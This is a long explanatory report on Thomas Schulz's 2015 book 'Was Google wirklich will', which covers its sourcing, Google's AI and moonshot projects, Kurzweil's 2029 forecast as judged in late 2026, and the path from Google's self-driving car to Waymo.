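# Thomas Schulz's "Was Google wirklich will" (2015) and its portrait of Google's AI ambitions

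## What is the book, and what does it rest on?

*Was Google wirklich will* ("What Google Really Wants") is a book about Google by the German journalist Thomas Schulz, then the Silicon Valley correspondent of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. Its subtitle, in English, is "how the most influential corporation in the world is changing our future". Most German readers knew Google for its search engine, its maps and the software on their phones. Schulz wrote about the company its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted it to become, which would also build driverless cars and robots and work on cancer therapies. He conducted more than 100 interviews at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The book came out in October 2015, when Google had a poor reputation in Germany and the European Union was taking action against it.

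### The author and the editions

Schulz was born in 1973. He studied political science in Frankfurt and, on a Fulbright scholarship, communications in Miami, and later worked on globalisation as a visiting scholar at Harvard. According to Redner & Perspektiven's *Thomas Schulz*, a German speakers' agency's profile, he has written for *Der Spiegel* since 2001. The magazine sent him to New York in 2008, where he covered Wall Street and the financial crisis, and then to San Francisco at the end of 2012 to build up its office there. Agence Eliane Benisti's *Frankfurt 2015* (2015), a catalogue of books on offer to foreign publishers at the Frankfurt Book Fair, dates the San Francisco move to 2011. Talarforum's *Thomas Schultz*, a Swedish agency's profile that misspells his name, gives the later date. Speakers' agencies tend to print what their speakers send them, so the second profile is hardly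 independent confirmation, but the later date presumably comes from Schulz himself and is therefore more likely to be right.

If so, he had been in Silicon Valley for a little under three years when the book appeared. He was an experienced business reporter who had won several prizes, including the Henri Nannen Prize, one of the best-known awards in German journalism. He had no training as an engineer, so he relied more on the people he interviewed when writing about technology than he would have when writing about finance.

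Schulz has since moved towards writing about medicine. Life Summit Berlin's conference speaker page, *Thomas Schulz*, lists a 2018 book on the future of medicine and a 2024 book on extending healthy life. It also lists him as chief reporter at *Der Spiegel* and, since 2024, a member of the advisory board of a centre for healthy longevity at Toulouse University Hospital. When the publisher advertised the Google book in 2015, it already included prolonging human life among the company's ambitions.

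Deutsche Verlags-Anstalt in Munich published the first edition of Schulz's book, a 334-page hardback, and Frank Arnold read the audiobook. Penguin Verlag published the paperback in July 2017. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's catalogue record for the paperback, *Was Google wirklich will* (2017), lists 332 pages, which suggests a reprint more than a revision, though page counts are a rough guide when the format changes. One Goodreads reader had already complained in February 2017 that parts of the book were out of date.

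It is unclear how well the book sold. Seoul Speakers, a Korean agency, credits Schulz with a number one bestseller in Germany that also sold to "several international markets". The agency doesn't name the list or the week, and Germany has several lists, including one for business books. The best known appears in *Der Spiegel*, Schulz's own employer. Redner & Perspektiven calls the book a bestseller without giving a position, and Life Summit Berlin calls it an international one. All three had a reason to make Schulz sound successful. The book probably reached a bestseller list, but Seoul Speakers is the only source for the number one position.

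There is slightly better evidence for the foreign sales. In 2022, a Korean reader of Schulz's book wrote on Goodreads about 구글의 미래 ("The Future of Google"), apparently a Korean translation. The reader found the translation so difficult that they used Google's translation software to get through it. Other translations may exist, but none appears in the sources. The publisher used the English title to offer the book abroad, but there seems to have been no English edition.

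### Google in 2015

By the time Schulz finished the book, Google was one of the world's largest companies. NBR's *Has Google peaked?*, published in the New Zealand business newspaper in May 2015, ranked it second in the world by market value and attributed its success to turning personal data into "advertising gold". A shop that sells running shoes, for example, can bid to advertise on searches for "running shoes". For each search, Google runs an automatic auction, ranks the advertisers by their bids and by how likely the user is to click, and charges the shop only if the user clicks its ad. The more Google knows about the user, the better it can estimate that likelihood, and the more a place on the page is worth.

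Advertising paid for nearly everything else the company did. Its annual report for 2015 shows revenue of about $75 billion, of which some $67 billion, or 90 per cent, came from advertising. The businesses outside Google proper took in less than half a billion dollars and lost about $3.6 billion. Few managers answerable to ordinary shareholders could sustain such losses for long, but Page and Brin held a special class of shares with ten votes each, which together gave them a majority of the votes. Their control is one reason why a book about what the two men wanted could also be read as a book about where the company was going.

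Page had been chief executive since 2011, when he took over from Eric Schmidt. Schmidt, an older manager hired in 2001 to steady a company whose founders were still in their twenties, stayed on as executive chairman. Brin oversaw Google X, a laboratory founded in 2010 for experimental projects outside Google's main business and later renamed X. Its projects were called moonshots, after the American programme to land people on the moon. Google used the term for attempts to solve a very large problem with a radical technical solution that might well fail. A faster search page would not qualify, because there is little doubt that engineers can build one.

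Much of this work, and of the search business, relied on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. Junk mail filtering is the usual illustration. In the older method, a programmer lists suspicious words and phrases, which senders soon learn to avoid. With machine learning, the programmer collects many thousands of messages that people have already marked as junk or genuine and feeds them to a program with many adjustable settings. The program classifies each message, compares its answer with the human label, and, if they differ, adjusts its settings slightly to bring the next answer closer. After enough rounds it can sort new messages, often by patterns that no one would have thought to write down. The method needs many examples and a lot of computing power, and Google had gained both through its ordinary products.

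In August 2015, Page announced a reorganisation. Google would become one of several companies owned by Alphabet, a new holding company that sells nothing itself. Search, advertising, maps, YouTube and the Android phone software stayed with Google, under a new chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The more distant ventures, including Google X, became sister companies or separate units. Page moved up to run Alphabet, with Brin as its president. The change took effect on 2 October, ten days before the book went on sale. Schulz must have had little time to cover it, and most of his interviews must describe the older, undivided company, in which Page was responsible for the advertising business and also pushed for the moonshots.

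### What the book covers

The book's text is not freely available online, and the German National Library has digitized only the paperback's table of contents. This report was written without the printed copy, so it relies on the publisher's descriptions, reviews, readers' comments, and Schulz's own articles and interviews.

The fullest outline of the book's order of topics comes from a reader's 2018 Goodreads review. According to the review, Schulz begins with Google's origins and Page's dreams, then turns to the moonshots: self-driving cars, contact lenses that measure blood sugar, and balloons that carry internet access to poor countries. The later part covers Google's conflicts with the European Union over privacy and whether automation through AI and robots will be good for people, which the reader says Google is optimistic about. The review is a thin source, and it wrongly describes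 American privacy law as stricter than European law, so the outline is probably more reliable on the order of topics than on the argument.

Redner & Perspektiven promoted Schulz's book as an account of what Google is working on, how the group is organised, which strategies its management follows and which political and ethical ideas influence its decisions. German librarians catalogued it under corporate policy, innovation management, search engines and electronic commerce, but not under artificial intelligence.

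The publisher seems to have been undecided about the tone. The blurb for German readers describes Google's leaders as firm believers that technology can change the world for the better, who are rebuilding the company step by step into a *Zukunftsmaschine*, or "future machine". The text for foreign publishers, in Agence Eliane Benisti's catalogue, opens with the common German picture of Google as a kraken in an ocean of data and goes on to describe a company that "soon wants to control our cars and our homes". It also mentions the future machine, but adds that the world of tomorrow is "first to be fabricated and then steered". Schulz may have written neither version. A buyer in 2015 might have expected a book about a vision from the first and one about a grab for power from the second, and German reviewers later argued over whether Schulz had been critical enough.

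### What interviews at headquarters can show

The publisher sold Schulz's book mainly on his access to Google, which was probably unusual for a German reporter but not unique. The blurb promises exclusive entry to an otherwise secretive company and insights into its "secret laboratories", and the shop description of the 2017 paperback repeats the claim of exclusivity. But about six years earlier, Ken Auletta had drawn on more than 150 interviews with Google's founders and executives for *Googled*, and his publisher spoke of "unprecedented access". Schmidt and his colleague Jonathan Rosenberg published their own book on how Google worked in 2014. The agency Redner & Perspektiven also uses "exclusive access" to describe Schulz's dealings with Apple and Facebook, so the phrase sounds more like agency language than a description of a particular arrangement.

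Auletta's case also gives some idea of how such access comes about. According to APO's *Large questions about a big corporation*, an article on his book in an Australian policy library, Google was not eager to take part but eventually agreed, and only one vice-president then refused to talk. Eleven of Auletta's interviews were with Schmidt. Schulz may also have interviewed some people more than once, so the figure of more than 100 interviews does not show how many different employees he met or how senior they were.

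Still, a hundred conversations are a lot of evidence about some things. If an executive spends an hour explaining why a project exists, the reporter hears its declared aim and the reasoning behind it first-hand, and can question the weak points, which he can't do with a press release. He can also compare accounts. If an engineer working on cars and a manager working on search independently give the same reasons for taking a risk, the idea has probably spread through the company. However, careful coaching by the press office would produce the same agreement, and a visitor can't easily tell the two apart. A visitor perhaps sees working culture best, because people reveal it unintentionally in what they boast about and in how they talk about a failed project.

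Google's motives are harder to establish, which is awkward for a book whose title means "What Google Really Wants". Google said its balloons were meant to bring the internet to people who had none, but more people online also means more people who search and see advertisements. Both reasons may have been sincere, and Schulz could have asked about the second directly. But an executive would deny that money was the point whether they cared only about access or only about revenue, so the answer couldn't settle the question. Spending decisions and internal correspondence are better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court forces their release, as happened with some of Google's emails and contracts in the American antitrust trial of 2023.

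Internal disputes are hard to see from headquarters because the people available there are the ones who stayed. Someone who argued against a project and lost may have left or learned to keep quiet, and employees who speak to a journalist with the company's approval have little to gain by describing the dispute. A correspondent also has reason to be tactful, since he will want to come back for the next story. None of this means that Schulz held anything back. He wrote for a magazine known for hostile reporting on powerful companies, and for a public already inclined to think badly of Google, so an angrier book might well have been easier to sell.

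Hardly any results existed yet, because most of what Google X was building in 2015 was a prototype or a plan. A reporter who sees a prototype run learns that it can run on that day and that stretch of road, and what its engineers expect of it. Nobody in Mountain View, however open, could have told him whether it would be an ordinary product ten years later.

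## What does the book say Google's leaders want from artificial intelligence?

Schulz (2015) described the plans of Silicon Valley's leading figures in *Tomorrowland*, an essay *Der Spiegel* published seven months before the book appeared. He called them ideologues with a clear agenda, who care less about money than Wall Street's bankers did and believe that technology can change humanity for the better. He was probably working on the book at the same time, so the essay is a good guide to his thinking, but the book may differ. Only two of the essay's four portraits, those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, are of people who had worked for Google.

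### Page and Brin

Larry Page seems to be the book's main character. The Goodreads reader's outline mentions his dreams near the start. The March essay describes Page as Thrun's close ally and an admirer of the Burning Man festival, while it mentions Sergey Brin only in a list of founders and chief executives. The published descriptions of the book don't show how Schulz contrasts the two men, but other sources give a fair idea of how they differed.

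Page grew up around computers. His father, a professor of computer science, worked on artificial intelligence, his mother taught programming, and his older brother co-founded an internet company that Yahoo bought in 2000 for $432 million in shares. Page is reserved and seldom gives interviews. Brin, a mathematician's son who left Moscow with his family at six, is more outgoing. Levy, in *In the Plex* (2011), a history of Google, reports that Brin stood out at Stanford even among very gifted students. According to Levy, Page was trying to work out there which comments on web pages deserved trust. He thought human raters impractical and unreliable, and realised that the links between web pages already provided the data he needed, since a link to a page is a kind of recommendation. Google's search ranking grew out of this idea.

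Both founders spoke publicly about AI before Schulz's book. In an interview in 2000, Page said that AI would be the ultimate version of Google, a search engine that understood everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. In a public conversation with the investor Vinod Khosla in July 2014, Brin said people should assume that machines would one day reason and think better than humans. Page thought people could work fewer hours, but Brin doubted that the need for labour would shrink soon, because people always want more.

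But not all of Google's progress in AI can be traced to the founders' wishes. At Davos in January 2017, Brin admitted that he had paid no attention to Google Brain, the company's main project on neural networks, even though it had started inside Google X, the laboratory he oversaw. He said that when he studied computer science in the 1990s, everyone knew that AI didn't work.

### The 10x rule and the Californian ideology

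Page's best-known rule, 10x, was that a new product should be ten times better than what exists, not ten per cent better. The reasoning is that a team can usually gain ten per cent by adjusting the existing design, as its competitors are also doing, but has to start again from the problem itself to gain a factor of ten. Managers learned the rule as company doctrine. "Think 10X, not 10%" is one of the maxims in Rosenberg and Schmidt's book, which grew out of an internal class they created for Google managers in 2010.

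The rule works best for goals that can be measured. A company can tell whether a balloon delivers internet access at a tenth of the usual price, but nobody can say what a translation ten times better than a decent one would look like. The rule also doesn't describe well how Google's machine learning improved. In May 2015, Sundar Pichai, then in charge of Google's products, said that its speech recognition got 8 per cent of words wrong, down from 23 per cent in 2013. Engineers achieved this nearly threefold improvement through many smaller ones.

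The political ideas that Schulz found in Silicon Valley are called the Californian ideology. Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, two British media theorists, coined the term in the mid-1990s for a mixture of 1960s counterculture, free-market belief and faith in technology. They meant it as criticism, but according to Schulz, Silicon Valley adopted it as a creed. Other German-language writers used similar ideas at the time. Turner (2014), writing in *Die Zeit*, argued that the profit motive couldn't explain Google or Uber without the valley's "hyper-individualist" culture. Watching America's *In the Valley of Lies*, a translated article from the weekly *der Freitag*, mocked a programmer who had compared Uber's lawbreaking to that of the civil rights activist Rosa Parks.

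Schulz gives little evidence about Google in particular. The strongest libertarian statements in the essay come from Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal, and the most aggressive behaviour from Uber. The evidence on Google is mainly Page's remark that Burning Man could be a model for a place to try new things without all the usual rules, and Thrun's complaints about laws. By then Thrun was spending most of his time on his own education company. The intellectual history is also questionable in places. Schulz lists Noam Chomsky with Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek as a source of the valley's libertarianism, although Chomsky is a left-wing critic of capitalism. Barbrook and Cameron had stressed how much Silicon Valley owed to public money, which applies to Google too, since an American government research programme helped pay for the Stanford work that led to its search engine.

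### What Google used machine learning for in 2015

By the time the book appeared, Google's customers were using machine learning every day, mostly without noticing. Since 2012, Android phones had recognised speech with the help of a neural network, a program made of many simple units linked by connections of adjustable strength. Engineers trained this network on transcribed recordings until it could estimate which speech sound each fraction of a second contained. A second program used these estimates to choose the most likely sequence of words.

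Google Photos, launched in May 2015, let people search their own pictures for "dog" or "beach" without having labelled any of them. Within weeks, the software had tagged a photograph of two Black people as gorillas, and Google apologised. Google Translate still relied mainly on a statistical method that matched phrases using large collections of human-translated documents. Google began replacing it with neural networks in late 2016. In search, a system named RankBrain turned words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. This let it relate queries that were new to Google, about 15 per cent of each day's total, to familiar ones. The press first reported on RankBrain on 26 October 2015, two weeks after Schulz's book went on sale.

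Google made its biggest bet on AI in January 2014, when it bought DeepMind, a London company, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence. In February 2015, a week before Schulz's essay, the company published results from a program that had learned to play 49 old Atari video games. Given only the screen image and the score, the program tried out moves and came to favour those that led to more points. In 29 of the games, it scored at least three-quarters as much as a professional tester.

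In the essay, Schulz mentions learning machines only briefly and doesn't explain how they learn. He may well explain it in the book, but the published descriptions are too short to tell.

### Kurzweil and the singularity

Google hired Ray Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language. He had helped develop the flatbed scanner and text-to-speech software, and held 19 honorary doctorates. Schulz portrays him as a soft-spoken 67-year-old who looks a little like Woody Allen and takes 150 pills a day, hoping to live until medicine can extend life indefinitely. Kurzweil told Schulz, "My ideas aren't radical any longer."

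Kurzweil's central idea is the singularity, a future point at which technical change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. In Schulz's account, several technologies speed each other up until humans and machines become very similar and civilisation jumps to a new level. Schulz also reports Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 computers will be able to do everything humans can, and do it better. A reader could easily take 2029 for the date of the singularity too, because Schulz leaves out Kurzweil's separate prediction, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, that the singularity will come in 2045.

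In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil traces the 2029 forecast to his 1999 book. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who questioned it at length in writing would take it for a human. That prediction is easier to check than Schulz's "everything", but much narrower.

How much to trust the date depends partly on Kurzweil's record. Schulz writes that he has often, though not always, been right, and cites his 1990 prediction that computers would beat humans at chess within eight years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives the deadline for the chess prediction as 2000 and adds that he correctly forecast in 1999 that military drones would be commonplace by 2009. In 2010, Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent. He had counted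 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, which included things he expected to come true a year or two late. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Many of the predictions are loosely worded, so the score depends heavily on who marks them. A good record of predicting gadgets ten years ahead is also only modest evidence that he can predict when human-level AI will arrive, which was thirty years away.

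Schulz claims that almost everyone in Silicon Valley believes in the singularity "in some form or another". He cites no survey, and that phrase could cover anyone who expects computers to keep improving. It's also unclear how much influence Kurzweil had at Google. He was one of many engineering directors and was not part of the company's top leadership. But Page had recruited him personally, and Google had given seed money to Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded to teach managers to stop thinking linearly. Its students aimed to create companies that would reach a billion people within ten years.

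### The arithmetic of doubling

Schulz borrows an example from Kurzweil to show why people underestimate this kind of growth. Thirty steps of one metre cover 30 metres. If the first step is one metre and each later step is twice as long as the one before, thirty steps cover 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 billion metres, which is nearly 27 times around the Earth. After 15 steps the walker has covered only 33 kilometres, and the last step accounts for half the total distance.

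Schulz's figures for computer chips don't fit together. He describes Moore's law as a doubling of chip power roughly every two years, and says that a processor from 2014 is 32 million times as powerful as Intel's first, from 1971. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives 21.5 doublings, or a factor of about 3 million. A factor of 32 million, more than ten times as large, requires about 25 doublings, or one every 21 months.

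"Powerful" may also mean something different in each case. Moore's law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. Intel's first processor had about 2,300 and its largest of 2014 had about 5.6 billion, some 2.4 million times as many, which is close to what doubling every two years would give. Schulz doesn't say what had grown by a factor of 32 million. The number looks a little suspicious because 25 doublings give 33,554,432, which is exactly 32 "million" in the units programmers use for computer memory. Someone may have calculated it from an assumed doubling time instead of measuring chips.

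Even if chips improved at a perfectly predictable rate, forecasters couldn't date human-level AI without knowing how much computing it requires, and estimates for the human brain differ enormously. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second plausible. If chip performance doubled every two years, it would take about 27 years to get from the bottom of that range to the top.

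Having fast hardware doesn't mean knowing what program to run on it. In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to imitate the brain's functions. When Schulz was writing, the fastest supercomputer, in China, could already do more than three times as many, but it couldn't hold a conversation. Kurzweil knew that hardware wasn't enough, and expected brain research to supply the missing methods by the late 2020s. His date may prove roughly right, but today's systems came mostly from new designs for neural networks, huge collections of text, and companies' willingness to buy far more chips each year.

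### Did Schulz write about dangers from AI itself?

It is unclear whether the book discusses AI as a danger in its own right. The Swiss shop Galaxus's description of Schulz's paperback mentions only public unease about what happens to the data Google collects, but it is too short to establish what the book leaves out. The March essay is longer and more informative. In it, Schulz worries about jobs, citing Thrun's view that software will permanently replace more and more of them, and about individual freedom, citing Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, in which people willingly surrender their lives to a digital company. He doesn't consider there that people might lose control of an AI system.

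Schulz almost certainly knew about the concerns over AI's risks. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had all warned about advanced AI between October 2014 and January 2015. DeepMind's founders had reportedly made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google, and in 2011 Legg had named AI as his number one risk for the century.

Schulz's choice of Kurzweil to speak about AI in the essay may partly explain the omission. According to The New Republic's *THE PROPHET*, Kurzweil has long tried to replace the film image of AI as a hostile outsider with one of humans and machines merging. But Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter on the dangers of new technologies, including AI, so Schulz could have asked him about them.

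There were also reasons to think the worry was premature. In Edge's *The Next Wave*, the technology reporter John Markoff described a contest that gave robots an hour to do eight tasks a person could finish in about five minutes. Most failed at the second, opening a door. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told anyone afraid of the Terminator to "just keep your door closed". The joke was fair about the robots of 2015, but software doesn't need to open doors, so the joke doesn't answer concerns about it.

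Page wanted much more from AI than better search results, if the physicist Max Tegmark's later recollection is correct. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark described an argument at a party in which Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of favouring his own species.

### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Google's AI has changed greatly since the book came out in 2015, when the company's software was labelling holiday photographs. Its Gemini models now write text and computer code, and can work through long tasks as agents. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) ranked Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early December, as Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*,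 a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of a 1980s prediction in number theory, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

The people who run Google's AI research now give dates close to Kurzweil's, or earlier. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Digg (November 2026), in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, reported Legg's provisional estimate of a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks one would expect of an ordinary person, will arrive within about 13 months. His view has changed little since 2011, when he gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence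 by 2028. Both men have spent their careers on this goal and work for a company that profits from confidence in it, but recent progress makes their dates much harder to dismiss than Kurzweil's was in 2015.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. For example, a system could meet Legg's standard and still be unable to repair a roof. Schulz's wording in 2015, that computers would do everything humans can and do it better, is much closer to Erdil's full automation than to Minimal AGI. The forecast in that strong form will probably fail in 2029, even if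 Hassabis and Legg are right.

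## What does the book report about Google X and the self-driving car, and what became of them?

Page and Brin created Google X as a laboratory for Sebastian Thrun, a German computer scientist who was leading Google's work on a self-driving car. The *San Jose Mercury News* reported in *Google X* (2014) that Thrun left in 2012. By the time Schulz conducted his interviews at headquarters, Astro Teller was running the laboratory day to day with the title "Captain of Moonshots". The Goodreads outline of Schulz's book lists some of the laboratory's projects but doesn't explain how Google chose them, a process Teller described many times.

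### How Google X chose and dropped projects

In a 2014 interview with Fortune, Teller said that a moonshot needs not only a huge problem and a radical solution but also some reason to believe that the necessary technology might work. He also wanted the solution to sound like science fiction, because he thought it was a bad bet to follow a path others had tried and count on being cleverer or working harder than they had.

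Before an idea that met all three conditions could become a project, the staff tried to show that it would fail. They spent almost a year looking for a reason to abandon the balloons, and took the idea seriously only after repeatedly "failing to fail". A team of about eight generalists did the early screening of ideas. In the December 2016 interview *Astro Teller, Captain of Moonshots at X, on the Future of AI*, Guizzo gives the rule for ordering the work, which is to start with the most likely reason the project won't succeed and leave the enjoyable parts for later.

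The order of the tests can save a lot of money. Suppose a quick calculation costs $10,000 and has an even chance of exposing a fatal flaw, while a prototype costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a different one. A team that starts with the calculation spends $510,000 on average, because half the time it never builds the prototype. A team that starts with the prototype spends about $1,009,000. Teller's own example was a proposal to harvest the energy of avalanches. The staff estimated how much energy a medium-sized avalanche releases and how many occur each year, and dropped the idea within half an hour.

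Employees will only look hard for flaws if they won't lose their jobs for finding one. In a Stanford talk, *Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots*, Teller (2016) described rewarding teams for the courage to find the biggest flaws. He told Guizzo that X moved good people to new projects when old ones stopped. He also said it kept a database of at least a hundred abandoned projects in case a missing technology, such as a much better battery, later became available.

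Page and Brin sometimes exempted an idea from part of the process by saying "Trust me on this one". The car team also had no early business plan, since Teller reasoned that self-driving cars would change the world so much that the details of a plan couldn't make the project fail. All of this is Teller's account of his own methods as head of the laboratory, and outsiders can't check how many good ideas X threw away.

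### The balloons, the kites and the other long shots

Schulz's publisher and readers mention the balloons, the robots and the wish to prolong life. The book probably also covers the flying wind generators and the quantum computers, which Google was developing at the same time. Calico, the ageing research company, and the quantum laboratory were both separate from Google X.

| Project | Aim around 2015 | What happened |
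|---|---|---|
| Loon | Internet access from balloons | Commercial service in Kenya from July 2020; Alphabet announced its closure in January 2021 |
| Makani | Cheap electricity from flying generators | Alphabet stopped funding it in February 2020 |
| Calico | Longer, healthier lives | A drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in a trial in January 2025; no drug on the market by then |
| Robotics | Robots for workplaces and homes | Alphabet agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed Everyday Robots in 2023 |
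| Quantum computers | Solving some problems far faster than ordinary computers | An important advance in error correction in December 2024, but no practical product by then |

A Loon balloon was about 12 metres tall and floated about 19 kilometres up, roughly twice as high as an airliner flies. It carried radio equipment but no engine. Winds at different heights blow in different directions, so software chose a height where the wind was blowing the right way. To sink, the balloon pumped air into an inner bag and became heavier, and to rise it let the air out. Teller told Guizzo that one balloon had stayed near Lima this way for more than two months.

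The engineers had therefore solved the part that sounded most far-fetched. Loon failed on cost, although X had announced an expansion to Mozambique as late as May 2020. Ordinary phone networks had meanwhile reached many of the people Loon was built for. X had spent a year trying to prove the idea unworkable without finding this problem, which was hard to test in a laboratory because it depended on future prices and on how fast competitors would build masts. One part of Loon, its system for sending data by light beams, survived as Taara, an independent company since 2025.

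The outer part of a wind turbine's blades generates most of the power, so Makani's engineers wanted to keep that part and do without the tower. They flew a wing on a tether in large circles, following the path of a blade tip. The wind turned small rotors on the wing, and a cable carried the electricity to the ground. The 2014 version had an 8.5-metre wing and circled at about 400 metres. By August 2016 the team had a 600-kilowatt machine, according to AIP's *Four Things You'll Find at Google's Moonshot Factory*. Makani promised to use far less material than a conventional turbine, but conventional turbines kept getting cheaper, and electricity buyers care mostly about price. X published Makani's technical material in September 2020 for anyone to use.

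Calico is harder to judge because Page, presenting it to Time in 2013, spoke of results in 10 or 20 years, and the later date is still seven years away. He also remarked that solving cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. That figure is plausible because most cancer patients are old, and many of those saved by a cure would soon die of something else. This is a reason to study ageing itself, which raises the risk of many diseases at once, but it isn't evidence that anyone knows how to slow ageing.

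Google had bought eight robotics companies by the end of 2013, before it had decided what the robots were for. Three years later, Teller told Guizzo that laundry on the floor was a problem to solve, but "personal robotics" was not. By then X had regrouped its roboticists into three or four teams. One became Everyday Robots, whose one-armed machines learned to sort rubbish and wipe tables in Google's offices.

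The quantum computers have come further. They store information in quantum bits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and for certain problems a program can make wrong answers cancel out. In December 2015 Google reported that a machine from the Canadian company D-Wave had solved a problem up to 100 million times faster than an ordinary processor core. But the researchers had designed the problem to suit the machine, and had compared the machine with one particular method on the ordinary processor. The later progress came from chips Google designed itself.

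### The pill that would find disease early

In November 2015, a month after his book appeared, Schulz told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the project that excited him most was a pill filled with nanoparticles (*Google co-founders' personal take on biotech*, 2015). The pill would take measurements inside the body for a device on the wrist to read. He said Google's scientists hoped to predict a person's health over the next few weeks, perhaps including a coming stroke. He also described the contact lens, which was to measure blood sugar without a needle.

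Google had announced the nanoparticle work in October 2014. The particles would carry molecules that stick to cancer cells, and a magnet in the wristband would gather the particles for counting. No such pill appears to have reached patients. Google partnered with the drug company Novartis on the lens, but Google's life-science company, by then called Verily, stopped work on it in 2018 because sugar levels in tears did not match those in blood reliably enough.

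In his March essay, Schulz reports that Google's scientists thought "all you have to do" about cancer is recognise it extremely early. This overlooks false alarms. Suppose 500 people in 100,000 have a hidden cancer, and a test catches 99 per cent of the cancers but also flags 1 per cent of healthy people. It will find 495 real cases and flag 995 healthy people, so about two out of three alarms will be false. A wristband that ran the test every day would keep adding false alarms. The idea may still work one day, but only with a far more accurate test.

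### Thrun and the car in 2015

Thrun is the engineer among the four people Schulz portrays in his essay. He was born in Solingen, studied in Bonn and became head of Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. In 2005 his team used a converted Volkswagen to win a Pentagon-sponsored desert race for driverless vehicles. *The robot man*, a profile on the website deutschland.de, says this was how Page noticed him.

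Schulz presents Thrun as a man who works through the world's problems in order. Thrun listed 20 areas in which he could change people's lives and put traffic safety first because, he said, driver error killed 1.2 million people a year. Schulz writes that the driverless car "has taken care of that item, leaving 19 more". He also reports that the German president, Joachim Gauck, replied "Mr. Thrun, you make me afraid" when Thrun presented his vision of the future at a dinner in Berlin.

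The portrait is lively and rather generous. By 2015 Thrun had been away from Google X for about three years, and Chris Urmson was leading the car project. The problem of traffic deaths also remained unsolved, and the World Health Organization estimated about 1.19 million for 2021. Thrun asked Schulz who said that cars couldn't fly, and he later ran Kitty Hawk, a flying-vehicle company funded by Page that closed in 2022.

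Schulz's most testable claim is that the car was now "indistinguishable" from cars with human drivers in busy city traffic. He doesn't say who made the comparison. The car sensed its surroundings with cameras, radar, and lasers that measured distance by timing reflected light. It compared what they detected with a detailed map that Google had made in advance, estimated what nearby people and vehicles would do next, and chose a path. On an ordinary stretch of a mapped street in good weather, a passer-by who ignored the equipment on the roof might well have noticed nothing odd.

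Google reported to California's motor vehicle authority that between September 2014 and November 2015, test drivers took over 341 times for safety reasons or because the system had detected a failure. The cars drove themselves about 424,000 miles in that period, so this happened about once every 1,240 miles, or roughly once a month at an average American's mileage. Google's simulations suggested that in 13 of these cases the car would have hit something if the driver had not taken over.

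The cars were also unusually cautious. In November 2015 a policeman in Mountain View stopped one for holding up traffic by driving at 24 miles an hour in a 35-mile-an-hour zone. More than a year after Schulz's essay, Teller told Guizzo that the cars still passed up safe gaps in traffic that a human would have taken. *MIT Technology Review* had reported in August 2014 that they couldn't handle heavy rain or snow and wouldn't recognise a police officer waving at traffic to stop. Schulz's claim was therefore too strong, though the cars were already very good compared with other robots.

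### From prototype to Waymo

People at Google expected the public to be riding in self-driving cars soon. In the autumn of 2012 Brin promised that ordinary people would be able to do so within five years, and *The robot man* reports Google as saying that the car could be generally available by 2017. In March 2015, the month of Schulz's essay, Urmson told an audience that his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one.

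Part of the delay came from Google's decision to build a car that never needed human help. It could have sold a system that drove most of the time and asked a human to take over when it ran into difficulty. But around 2012 it had found that people stop paying attention when the car drives well, and then aren't ready to take over. Teller called building a fully self-driving car much harder, because it had to be reliably safer than a human driver before the company could use it widely.

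In October 2015, about a week after Schulz's book came out, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of the prototypes. The project became a separate Alphabet company, Waymo, in December 2016. Some families in the Phoenix area got rides with a safety driver in 2017, so Brin was right in a narrow sense. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Sigma Pi Sigma's *The Four Things You'll Find At Google’s “Moonshot Factory” Today* had predicted in 2016 that the cars would reach the market by 2020, which was also roughly right, but only for that area.

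By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. By November its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, or about 16 per car per day. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that Waymo would soon begin mapping streets and testing in Germany with specialist drivers at the wheel.

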